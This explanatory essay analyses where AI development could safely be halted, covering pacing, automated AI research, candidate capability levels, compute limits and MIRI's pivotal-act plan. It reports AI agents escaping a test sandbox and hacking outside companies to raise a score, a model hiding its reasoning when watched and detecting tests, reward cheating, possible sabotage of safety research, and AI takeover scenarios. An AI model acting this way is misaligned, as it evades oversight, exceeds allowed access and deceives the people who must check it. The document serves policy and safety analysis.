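# Safe stopping points for AI development

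## What a safe stopping point is

A safe stopping point is a level of AI capability at which the companies and governments building the most capable AI systems could stop making them more capable without leaving the world in danger. People who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether to stop. Where to stop is a separate question, and it is harder than it looks because existing AI systems would remain after a halt, rivals may continue development, and halts tend to end.

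A stopping point is safe only if it meets three conditions. The AI developed by then must not be able to cause a catastrophe that people could neither prevent nor reverse. Everyone else must also stay at or below that level of capability. Finally, the halt must be able to last until the reason for it is gone.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of advancing to a stronger model (step hazard) from the danger of having a model of a given strength in the world at all (state hazard). A halt removes step hazard but not state hazard, so if a developer stops one model too late, the danger from that model remains. If the newest system carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per month, the chance of catastrophe is about 11 percent over a one-year halt (1 − e^(−0.12)) and about 70 percent over a ten-year halt (1 − e^(−1.2)). Safety research during the halt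 might lower the monthly risk, but if it doesn't, stopping at that level only delays catastrophe.

Now suppose the latest system is safe enough to keep, but only one company has stopped. A rival that is a year behind and keeps going will catch up in a year and then overtake it. The company that stopped gains a year at most, and the developer that was less willing to wait is then in the lead. A year is realistic because Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, that the leading country's closest rival would need about that long to catch up if the frontier stopped advancing.

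For the last condition, suppose that two governments agree on a two-year halt and everyone complies, but the safety problem that prompted it takes six years to solve. Chip factories keep working during the halt. If the supply of computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, developers resume with sixteen times as much of it and may get through the dangerous stage of development faster than they would have before. The two years of safety research still help, but the halt ends before the problem is solved. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a halt that lasts until development can continue without the risks that prompted it. (Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.) They concede that the political will for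 such an agreement does not yet exist.

### How developers make frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes how developers build these models. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They then connect the model to other software. An agent is a model with access to tools,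 such as a web browser, and code that lets it plan and act over many steps.

Nobody writes the rules by which a finished model works. In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI "grown more than designed" and describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Developers find out what a model can do through tests, called evaluations, after much of the capability is already there. This makes it hard to stop just short of a given level.

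Once training ends, the weights are in effect a large file. Running that file to answer a user's question is called inference, and it does not make the model more capable. So training can stop while existing models stay in use. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said in a 2026 episode that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using today's chatbots exactly as they do now. In Gan's terms, a developer divides its computing power (compute) among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safe. A halt needs to stop only the capability research.

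A ban on large pre-training runs alone would still let developers improve models through post-training and by giving them more compute while they work on a problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from these two methods.

### AI that builds AI

AI systems now do a good part of the intellectual work of designing new models, which is called automated AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open safety problem, how far a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and scored progress as the share of a known performance gap that they recovered. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent in about a week, while the agents recovered 97 percent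 in 800 cumulative hours of work, using roughly $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in mid-August the company's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a human in its research organisation. The company said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, and they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

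If that remaining human part shrinks to little or nothing, the result is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a more capable successor. People disagree about how fast this would go. Chips may run short, research may yield less for each unit of effort, and whatever people still do by hand becomes the bottleneck, as code review already has at Anthropic. But the policy analyst Samuel Hammond expects leaps that used to take three to six months to come at least every 24 hours. At that pace, a developer that stopped a week late would overshoot its intended level by at least seven model generations, whereas at the older pace a week would make little difference.

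### Halting, pausing, pacing and withholding

A halt is a stop to the development of more capable AI, while existing systems may stay in use. A pause is a halt intended from the start to be temporary. Both terms refer to development as a whole. Stopping work on one model can have much less effect, because researchers can move to others. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent the following week, but its researchers moved to other models, and the increase there offset about 85 percent of the drop.

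Pacing means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers the industry, quotes the researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to the car. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It has suggested several ways to pace a company. One is to have the company devote at least 70 percent of its compute to customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research.

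In Gan's model, a developer at full speed uses half its compute for capability research, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Cutting the share from 50 percent to 5 would slow research to a little under a third of its former speed. But total compute keeps doubling every six months, so after about 20 months the developer would have as much research compute as it had before the cut. Pacing also doesn't reduce step hazard by itself, since the same gains still arrive, and it adds months of state hazard. It helps only if people use the extra months to make the later models safer.

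Withholding a finished model from release does not slow progress in AI capabilities. Someone could still steal the model, and its developer can use it to help develop the next one. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, observe that AI companies already seem to work with their best models in-house for weeks or months before the public gets them. Withholding a model can protect the public from its misuse, but it can also hide how capable the most advanced models have become.

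### Why developers now raise the question

As of December 2026, AI systems prove open mathematical conjectures, carry out research projects lasting days, and design working viral genomes. Pachocki thinks they are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. They still need a lot of human direction in choosing what to work on.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, who until then had been a leading advocate of speed, told an interviewer, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."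 That month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

In September, Pachocki went further, writing that no developer has solved alignment (getting an AI system's goals and conduct to match what people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Companies rarely say such things about their main product. These statements may require little sacrifice while nobody else is stopping, but OpenAI did sacrifice something in its two weeks, and the employees were asking for tools that could one day restrict their own employers.

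### What people fear, and the case against stopping

The most common fear is loss of control. The July escape was a small case of this, in which agents pursued an assigned goal by means that nobody had approved. Fist and Khan worry that capability will grow faster than the methods for monitoring and containing it, and that a model with harmful tendencies might end up in charge of building its successors. Misuse is a separate danger, since it needs only a person with bad intentions and a capable enough model. Engineered viruses are the hardest example, because defenders may be unable to develop and distribute protection in time. The third concern is concentration of power, because a company whose internal models are far ahead of everyone else's could gain a decisive advantage in hacking, persuasion or economic strength. Fist and Khan call this last concern speculative and say that all three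 are difficult to evaluate with existing evidence.

Some people think the danger is overstated, either because progress may flatten before it reaches anything catastrophic or because ordinary care may be enough. Anthropic lists a flattening among its possible futures but considers it unlikely. Dean Ball, who works on long-range strategy at OpenAI, thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well with "even moderate prudence", but he still signed the employees' request. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, asks sceptics what they would want done if they changed their minds. He recommends "building the brakes" to readers who do take loss of control seriously, which means securing the option to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. His argument is a good one, but it supports having that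 option much more strongly than it supports using it.

Some people accept that AI development is dangerous but object that waiting is harmful too. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a broader argument, based on the fact that people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 with superintelligent medicine. On those assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

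The figure compares launching now with never launching, but a halt only delays the launch. If people have an average of 40 years left, a simple model with a constant death rate has about 2.5 percent of them dying in each year of waiting. (The actual rate is now under 1 percent, based on the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites.) In this model, a one-year halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2.5 percentage points. Whether it would do so depends on how quickly safety research reduces that chance, which Gan points out nobody has measured. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, and anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept longer delays.

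For many settings of Bostrom's model, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it in full, though Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. This pause is a very late stopping point, and it works only if AI at that level is safe to keep during it.

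## Choosing the level of AI at which to stop

Anyone who wants to halt AI development has to decide how far to go first. Stopping earlier leaves people with weaker AI, which is safer to keep but less useful for solving the safety problem that made them stop. Most proposals fall near one of four levels: today's models, AI just short of fully automating AI research, the most capable AI that people can still control, and AI able to secure the world against rivals.

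### Four candidate levels

In 2023 the campaigners Barten and Meindertsma called on governments to prohibit training any model likely to exceed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, until researchers had decisively solved alignment. Stopping at today's models requires no forecast of the next model's abilities, and it forgoes less of AI's benefit than one might expect. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) thinks people have only begun to use what existing models can do. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who expected models of GPT-4's generation alone to power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". But models become more capable every year, and a halt now would keep systems far beyond GPT-4, including agents like those that broke out of OpenAI's testing environment in July.

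A stop this early may also have to last a long time. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, say that a global halt might require decades of research before development could safely resume. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* reports that, as of early 2024, MIRI's leaders wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the resulting smarter humans. People who expect so little safe help from AI would lose almost nothing by stopping early, so they have a reason to accept a long wait.

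The AI Futures Project uses the name "Plan S" for stopping at today's level of AI, and thinks such a stop would plausibly collapse within about a decade into another dangerous race. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the project would prefer Plan S if an international deal were stable and if stronger AI either did little for safety or added more danger than help. It leans towards thinking that neither condition holds, but is unsure.

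The next level up is just short of fully automated AI research. AI would run most experiments and write nearly all the code, but people would still choose the direction, so progress would stay slow enough for them to follow. In *When To Stop AI*, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt told the magazine editor Gardels that the clear danger lies in recursive self-improvement, autonomy and AI setting its own goals. There may not be much time left to stop before AI research is fully automated. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a more than 60 percent chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

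The trouble with this level is that automation arrives by degrees. No single event separates AI that does 90 percent of the research from AI that does all of it, and the last stretch may go quickly because AI is doing most of the work. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggests restricting the use of AI instead of its capability. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard says that by definition the frontier would then not advance. But a company in second place could use the top model to overtake the leader, and then the frontier would have advanced after all. (Howard himself opposes slowing down.)

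Some people would go a little further and pause around the point of full automation. One commenter on *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* guesses, with very low confidence, that a well-run one-year pause at that point would cut the risk from about 40 percent to 20. That reduction would easily justify the wait in the simple model based on Bostrom's assumptions, where a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2.5 percentage points. The commenter also thinks a one-year pause is much easier to get than a 20-year one, which is a good reason to prefer a late stop, but only if a year is enough to solve the problem.

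The third candidate is the most capable AI that people can still control. Control here means keeping an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to, for example by monitoring it and limiting its access to other systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a stop of this kind, which it calls Plan A. Under this plan, the US and China would halt new training runs while they negotiate, then resume under rules that open each country's research to the other. They would pause again once AI matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

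Under the plan described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, independently trained AIs monitor one another while teams of testers attack the defences. Researchers then use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (methods for reading what goes on inside a neural network) to make expert-level AIs that are genuinely honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every possible situation. Those AIs could help align stronger ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, still estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of catastrophe under the plan.

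Plan A assumes that control works up to about the level of top experts. If control fails at a lower level, the pause has to come sooner, so the stopping level depends on how well the particular people using the AI can control it, as well as on the AI itself. In a reply to Carlsmith, the alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from the most capable one it would deploy safely in practice.

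At the highest level, AI could stop anyone else from building uncontrolled superintelligence, so the halt would no longer depend on rivals' goodwill. But an AI that could do this could probably also overpower the people who built it, and they would be relying on it not to. MIRI once planned along these lines. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that performed such a task if its chance of killing more than a billion people was less than 50 percent. Accepting that risk makes sense only to someone who thinks extinction is otherwise close to certain.

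### Where harmless AI ends

All four choices depend on where AI becomes dangerous. In *Where are the red lines for AI?*, posted in August 2022, the writer Karl von Wendt asked what a global law against dangerous AI should prohibit. He thinks AI becomes dangerous before it matches people at solving problems in general. An AI that was superhuman at strategy and persuasion might manipulate people into a nuclear war even if it could not recognise an image or control a robot. An AI that matched people at general problem-solving would already be far ahead of them in memory, speed and access to data.

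Von Wendt lists seven properties that could make an AI more dangerous: broad capabilities, complexity, opaqueness, a detailed model of the world, strategic awareness, instability, and computing power. An AI has strategic awareness if it understands that it is part of the world it acts on. Such an AI could work out, for instance, that it will fail at its task if someone switches it off. An unstable AI keeps changing after training, perhaps by learning as it works.

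He gives no threshold for any of these, and most of them don't help much in choosing a stopping point today. GPT-4 was already broad, complex, opaque and well informed, and it caused no catastrophe. Strategic awareness and instability look more promising, because strategic awareness affects whether an AI would resist correction, and instability affects whether last month's test results still hold.

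One commenter replied that an AI which only predicts what a skilled person would do next might match people at most tasks without threatening anyone. If that's right, capability alone can't determine where to stop, because the danger also depends on what the AI is trying to do. But developers can't reliably check an AI's aims, so a cautious government would have to set the limit as if the aims were bad.

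Von Wendt deliberately left internet access off his list. People treat dynamite as dangerous even when there is no match nearby, and he thinks they should treat an AI the same way if it would be dangerous once connected. Another commenter objected that dynamite is explosive from the start, whereas an AI gains its most dangerous abilities through extensive interaction with the outside world during training. That may be a good reason to restrict such training, but once a model has those abilities, von Wendt's rule is safer because an AI kept offline may not stay offline, as the July escape at OpenAI shows.

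### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre, who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would forbid AI that is at once highly autonomous (it acts with little human oversight), highly general (it can take on many kinds of task and learn new ones) and highly intelligent (it matches or beats top human experts).

AI that lacks at least one of the three traits (autonomy, generality and high capability) could still be allowed. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but does little else. A general and very capable system might be acceptable if it only answered questions. Aguirre calls such systems Tool AI, provided people can keep them under control. He would still closely regulate those with two of the three traits.

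Aguirre would use strict legal liability and licensing to keep companies away from the forbidden combination, and limits on computing to rule out superintelligence. No more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) could go into a model, and no system could run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. When he wrote this in March 2025, no existing model had reached the first limit. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the limit. It also finds that the computing used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, doubling about every five months. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so newer models may already be over the limit.

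The speed limit is looser for some systems than for others. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to produce text as fast as a person handles it, so the limit would let it run at 10,000 to 100,000 times human speed. Models that reason at length before they answer need far more computation. OpenAI's o3 used roughly 10^20 FLOP per second to match human speed on hard puzzles, so the limit would hold it to about human speed.

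Both limits weaken as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study showing that the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models followed the same trend, after two and a half years 10^27 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^28 now. Aguirre accepts that governments might have to lower the limits or replace them with rules based on risk.

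Aguirre claims that Tool AI can deliver "(almost) everything humanity wants". He argues that physicists and doctors already exist and need powerful tools more than replacements. He concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer, but thinks almost everyone will still benefit if people wait until they can build stronger AI safely. That is true if the wait is short, but at the death rate of 0.75 percent a year that Carlsmith uses, at least a fifth of the people alive today would die during a 30-year wait.

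Carlsmith likes the idea of steering AI towards safer designs but suspects that the trade-offs will be harsher than Aguirre hopes. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on one of the three traits tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Developments since he wrote support this. According to the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, today's AI can do a great deal without human supervision and outperforms specialists in some fields. The most capable systems are also general-purpose models. So Aguirre's gates are now close to the first of the four levels, and may be below it.

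### The case for going further

The main argument for going beyond today's models before stopping is that stronger AI could do much of the safety work. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to radically improve safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The safety work includes alignment research and better ways to evaluate risk and check that rivals are keeping an agreement.

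Suppose people can manage only one year of restraint. If they use it before AI reaches the sweet spot, they get a year of mostly human research. If they use it within the sweet spot, they get a year of work from huge numbers of fast AI researchers. Beyond the sweet spot, that work would come from systems that might be able to take over.

Carlsmith doubts that restraint works like a fixed budget. An early halt might make a later one easier, because governments would have practised the negotiations and built ways to check compliance. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards dangerous AI and promises to stop at the last moment. AI within the sweet spot could probably also speed up capability research, so stopping there takes more discipline than stopping earlier.

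It is also unclear how much further developers need to go. Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents suggests that existing models can do some useful safety research, though this falls well short of the radical improvement Carlsmith has in mind. Still, a halt today would keep a good deal of AI help that a halt at GPT-4 would have given up, so the case for delaying a halt is weaker than it was in 2023.

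### Whether the range exists and is wide enough

There is a sweet spot for stopping only if AI becomes very useful for safety before it can overpower people. Suppose we measure capability in months of progress at today's pace, and AI becomes very useful for safety at month 12 and dangerous at month 18. Developers can then stop at month 13 or 14, with strong AI help and some room for error.

Suppose the two numbers were swapped, so that AI became dangerous at month 12 and very useful at month 18. A developer that stopped at month 11 would be safe but would have only weak help from AI. One that continued until month 18 would get strong help, but from a system well past the point at which it could take over. Carlsmith calls this a "no sweet spot view". Anyone who holds it should want to stop before month 12 and leave most of the alignment work to people.

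Better precautions can change the second case. If secure computer systems, close monitoring and defences against engineered viruses moved the dangerous threshold from month 12 to month 20, they would create a two-month range. Carlsmith thinks AI could help build these defences. People therefore have some control over the two thresholds, and work on defences is valuable even to those who disagree about which threshold comes first.

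Even if a range exists, it may be too narrow to stop in. In the first case it covers six months of progress, but if AI made research ten times faster from month 12, developers would cross it in about 18 days. Within that time they would need to notice they were in the range, agree to stop, and stop. Carlsmith also worries that AI will learn to automate capability research well before it can help much with safety. If the tenfold speed-up began at month 10, the last two months of progress before the range would take only six days, leaving developers less time to prepare.

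*AI 2040* forecasts that, by default, only two months will separate AI at the level of top experts from superintelligence. If AI becomes uncontrollable somewhere between the two, a developer that wants to stop at the most capable controllable AI has less than two months to do so. Once everyone has stopped, the shortness of this period matters much less, since people can stay at that level for as long as the halt holds. This favours slowing down well before AI reaches the level of top experts, even for someone who wants to stop between that level and superintelligence.

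### Whether people can trust AI's help with safety

Even a wide range is of little use if AI does the safety work badly. An AI that wanted power might sabotage alignment research while doing honest work on everything else. An AI with no such plan might still produce work that looks good but is wrong. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* reports Wentworth's view that this second failure, which he calls slop, is the more likely route to disaster. Monitoring an AI for signs of scheming would not catch slop, because the AI isn't hiding anything.

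Both failures are dangerous only if people can't tell good safety research from bad. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith replies that some safety research is fairly easy to check. When an AI proposes a way to detect lying in models, researchers can train a model to lie and see whether the method works. Conceptual research, such as an argument that a method which works on current models will also work on much smarter ones, is harder to check. Carlsmith hopes to automate experimental research first and use the results to help automate conceptual research.

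Anthropic's experiment is consistent with this, since the agents had a scoring rule to work to, but their result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Such differences between smaller and larger models matter most for a stopping point, because the purpose of the research is to make the next, stronger system safe. Here people could find the difference by testing larger models that already existed, but they can't safely do that with a superintelligence.

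Carlsmith takes these worries seriously but thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI help before really trying it. Trying it doesn't have to wait for stronger models. If the AI systems of 2026 produce alignment research that experts can check and that keeps working on larger models, the case for going further strengthens. If they mostly produce slop, a more capable model might just produce slop that is harder to spot.

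### Is capability a single scale?

Aguirre points out that intelligence has many dimensions, and that AI can be far beyond people in some and well below them in others. Current models, for example, are much better at hacking than at choosing what to work on. The argument so far represents capability as one number that rises over time. Wentworth considers this an oversimplification, but a reasonable one for a toy model.

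Reducing a model's capabilities to a single number can mislead someone choosing where to stop. Suppose two models are each scored out of 100 on hacking and on alignment research. People can contain a model that scores up to 80 on hacking, and they need one that scores at least 60 on alignment research. The first model scores 90 on hacking and 50 on alignment research, so it is dangerous and not much help. The second scores 60 and 70, so it is safe enough to keep and useful. Their average scores are 70 and 65, so a limit of 75 on the average would allow both.

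Developers might therefore do better to aim for a particular mix of skills than for an overall level. Carlsmith thinks there may be many designs that keep much of the benefit with less of the danger, such as narrower systems or ones with short-term goals. A developer can probably build an excellent protein-folding system that can't hack anything, but it will be much harder to build an excellent alignment researcher that couldn't also improve AI. An AI that is good at alignment research needs to be good at writing code and running machine-learning experiments, and these skills also speed up capability research. It also needs to understand how a model might evade oversight, which would help it escape if it wanted to.

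Carlsmith prefers approval at each stage of development to a single pause at a level chosen in advance. Stage-by-stage approval would let regulators reject a model because of its hacking ability and approve another that was just as good at mathematics.

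## Using powerful AI to make the world secure before stopping

The idea of using AI to stop anyone else from building uncontrolled superintelligence is older than today's chatbots. One careful group would build the least powerful AI that could do this, use it, and then stop developing more powerful AI.

MIRI (2017) set out the reasoning in a fundraising post, working backwards from a good long-run future. People would first need a "stable period", with enough time to work out what they want from the future and how to align fully autonomous AI. Before that, someone would have to use new technology to end the "acute risk period", in which AI might soon cause an existential catastrophe and everyone has to make decisions in a hurry. MIRI expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work) to arrive before this technology, so developers would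 probably use an early AGI to create it.

MIRI called this system a "minimal aligned AGI", and wanted it to have "the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period". Some readers took this to mean a minimally aligned AGI, so MIRI added a note explaining that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and keep its capabilities low, since each extra capability makes alignment harder. MIRI was describing the most likely route to a good outcome, not proposing to build the AGI itself. It believed that no existing project was fit to take that route.

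Yudkowsky calls the task the AGI would be used for a "pivotal act", which he defined as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He made the definition strict on purpose. An AI that only proves theorems would not qualify, because it might help mathematics, which might help alignment, but other developers would carry on as before. He would count an AI that scanned the brains of fifty researchers and ran them as simulations at 10,000 times normal speed, because each could then do 10,000 years of alignment work in one calendar year. The standard example, given in the wiki entry *Pivotal act*, is to build tiny self-replicating machines and use them only to "melt all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI.

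An AI too weak to threaten anyone, such as Google Maps, can't perform a pivotal act. So the plan depends on finding a pivotal act that needs a much safer AI than the AIs it would prevent. The standard example doesn't seem to qualify, because it needs an AI that can design self-replicating machines, and such an AI could probably design weapons too.

### Build, confirm, act, stop

In the first of the plan's four steps, a careful developer has to build AGI before anyone else, with enough of a lead to spend time on safety. MIRI wanted the project to have tight security, secret research, trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good, among other things. It also wanted developers to be able to explain what each part of the system was working on and why, which they can't do for today's frontier models.

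A careful developer can also lose its lead. If it is six months ahead and the safety work takes nine, a careless rival catches up three months before the work is finished. Thieves may also steal the model and end the lead overnight. A developer that aims for the minimum capability may get more than it wanted from a training run, so the design has to fail safely even if the system is much smarter than planned.

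Next, the developer has to confirm that the AGI is aligned well enough for one narrow task. This is easier than full alignment. Alignment researchers sometimes use the example of making two strawberries that are identical down to the cell, which would take superhuman biology but very little knowledge of what people value. However, the AI would still have broad abilities, and the developer has to know that it won't use them for anything else. The developer also can't rehearse the real task beforehand.

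Alignment tests already have problems. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra model could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Testing would still soon catch an AI that misbehaved every time it failed to spot a test, but it would miss one that misbehaved only when it was sure nobody was watching. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2026) adds that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

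Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its AGI is aligned. Its tests pass 90 percent of aligned systems, but also 30 percent of misaligned ones. The chance that the AGI is aligned and passes is 54 percent, and the chance that it is misaligned and passes is 12 percent. So if the AGI passes, there is still an 18 percent chance that it is misaligned (12 ÷ 66). That result would help the developer decide what to study next, but the risk is far too high to justify letting the AI act on the whole world.

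The act has to reach every competing project, including secret ones, before their owners can respond. It also mustn't start a war. A nuclear-armed government whose chips had just been melted would have good reason to call it an attack, and could retaliate. A gentler act would be for the AI to solve alignment in full, faster than people could. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has a related hope. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that he wants to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. But even if alignment were solved, a careless rival might build AI without using the solution.

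The leader may also not be far enough ahead to act. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that no new model will give its developer a decisive advantage, because models require a lot of capital, improve slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly. If he is right, a pivotal act is out of reach but also less necessary, since no careless developer could suddenly produce an AI that overpowers everyone else. Automated research could change this. A developer with a three-month lead whose AI made research ten times faster would make 30 months of progress, at the old pace, before its rival got the same speedup.

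Finally, the developer has to stop, and everyone else has to stay stopped. Factories can make new chips, so melting the old ones would delay others by a few years at most. After that, either governments or the AI would have to enforce the halt. Even an AI with only a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month would have about a 30 percent chance of causing one over 30 years. The developer would at least have no rival to race, but nobody could force it to stop.

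### The odds of getting through all four steps

To illustrate how the risks combine with invented numbers, suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a careful developer builds the AGI first, a 60 percent chance that it correctly confirms alignment, a 70 percent chance that the act works, and an 80 percent chance that the developer then stops and the halt lasts. The chance that all of this happens is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 24 percent. Even if the developer were certain to get alignment right, the chance would be only 39 percent.

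This multiplication is correct only if each number is the chance of success given that the earlier steps have succeeded. People who estimate each step on its own can easily go wrong, because the same things affect several steps. For example, suppose the leading developer is equally likely to be competent, with a 90 percent chance of success at each step, or sloppy, with a 50 percent chance. The average chance at each step is 70 percent, which suggests a 24 percent chance of overall success (0.7⁴). The true figure is about 36 percent, the average of the competent developer's 66 percent and the sloppy developer's 6 percent. But sloppy developers may move faster, which would make them more likely to lead. If the leader has a four in five chance of being sloppy, the chance of overall success falls to 18 percent.

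Making the AI more powerful makes it more likely to succeed at the act but harder to confirm safe. A weak AGI might have an 80 percent chance of being confirmed safe and a 30 percent chance of carrying out the act, while a strong one might have 30 percent and 80 percent. Either way, the chance of getting through both steps is 24 percent. An AGI of intermediate strength, with 60 percent for each, would have a 36 percent chance. This is why MIRI put so much weight on building no more capability than the act requires.

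Failures also differ in how bad they are. If a developer wrongly decides its AGI is aligned, the result may be catastrophic, but if it recognizes that the AGI is misaligned, it can refuse to use it and lose only time.

### One group acting for everyone

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that planning such an act does harm long before anyone has an AI that could carry it out. He considers an AI company that intends to shut down all the others by force, which for him includes hacking, sabotage and threats. Rivals will hear about the plan, perhaps from staff who leave, and fear for their property and even their safety, so they will hurry and take more risks. The company will also have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Critch expects them to get on badly with outsiders and with each other, and to feel pressure to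 use the AI before anyone can stop them. If he's right, the plan leaves less time to confirm that the AI is aligned.

Critch agrees that one safe AGI won't protect people if the world lets careless projects continue. But he denies that its developer has to stop them itself. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the industry. He would even like humanity to have ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, as long as AI companies aren't the ones planning to build them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests reaching safety through many acts by many people and institutions. This takes more coordination, but nobody has to take such an extreme risk.

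One reader replied that people who favour pivotal acts have usually given up on persuading governments, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. This reply was stronger in 2022 than it is now. The hacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were close to the kind of demonstration Critch had in mind. By September, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'*, two members of the US Congress had introduced a bill to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists. But the bill is still far from becoming law, and there may not be years to wait.

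Another reader asked why a safe AGI would need to shut anyone down when it could instead help people defend themselves, for example by producing vaccines quickly and deterring attackers. That could work if defences keep up with attacks, but they may not keep up with engineered viruses. The same reader admitted that a cautious project might spend so much time on safety that less cautious ones overtook it.

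Even a successful pivotal act would mean a small group deciding the future of eight billion people without their consent. Defenders can answer that careless developers are already risking those people's lives without asking them. This is a good reason for someone to stop those developers, but it doesn't give a private company the right to do so. A national AI project would have some mandate at home, but none abroad.

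The group might also keep its power. An AI that can disable every rival can do many other things for its owner, and once the rivals were disabled, nobody could make the owner give it up. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Kokotajlo warns that companies that succeeded in controlling superintelligence would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history". MIRI recognized that the leaders would need to be trustworthy, but it is very hard to predict how people will behave once nobody can remove them.

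### Outnumbering the careless

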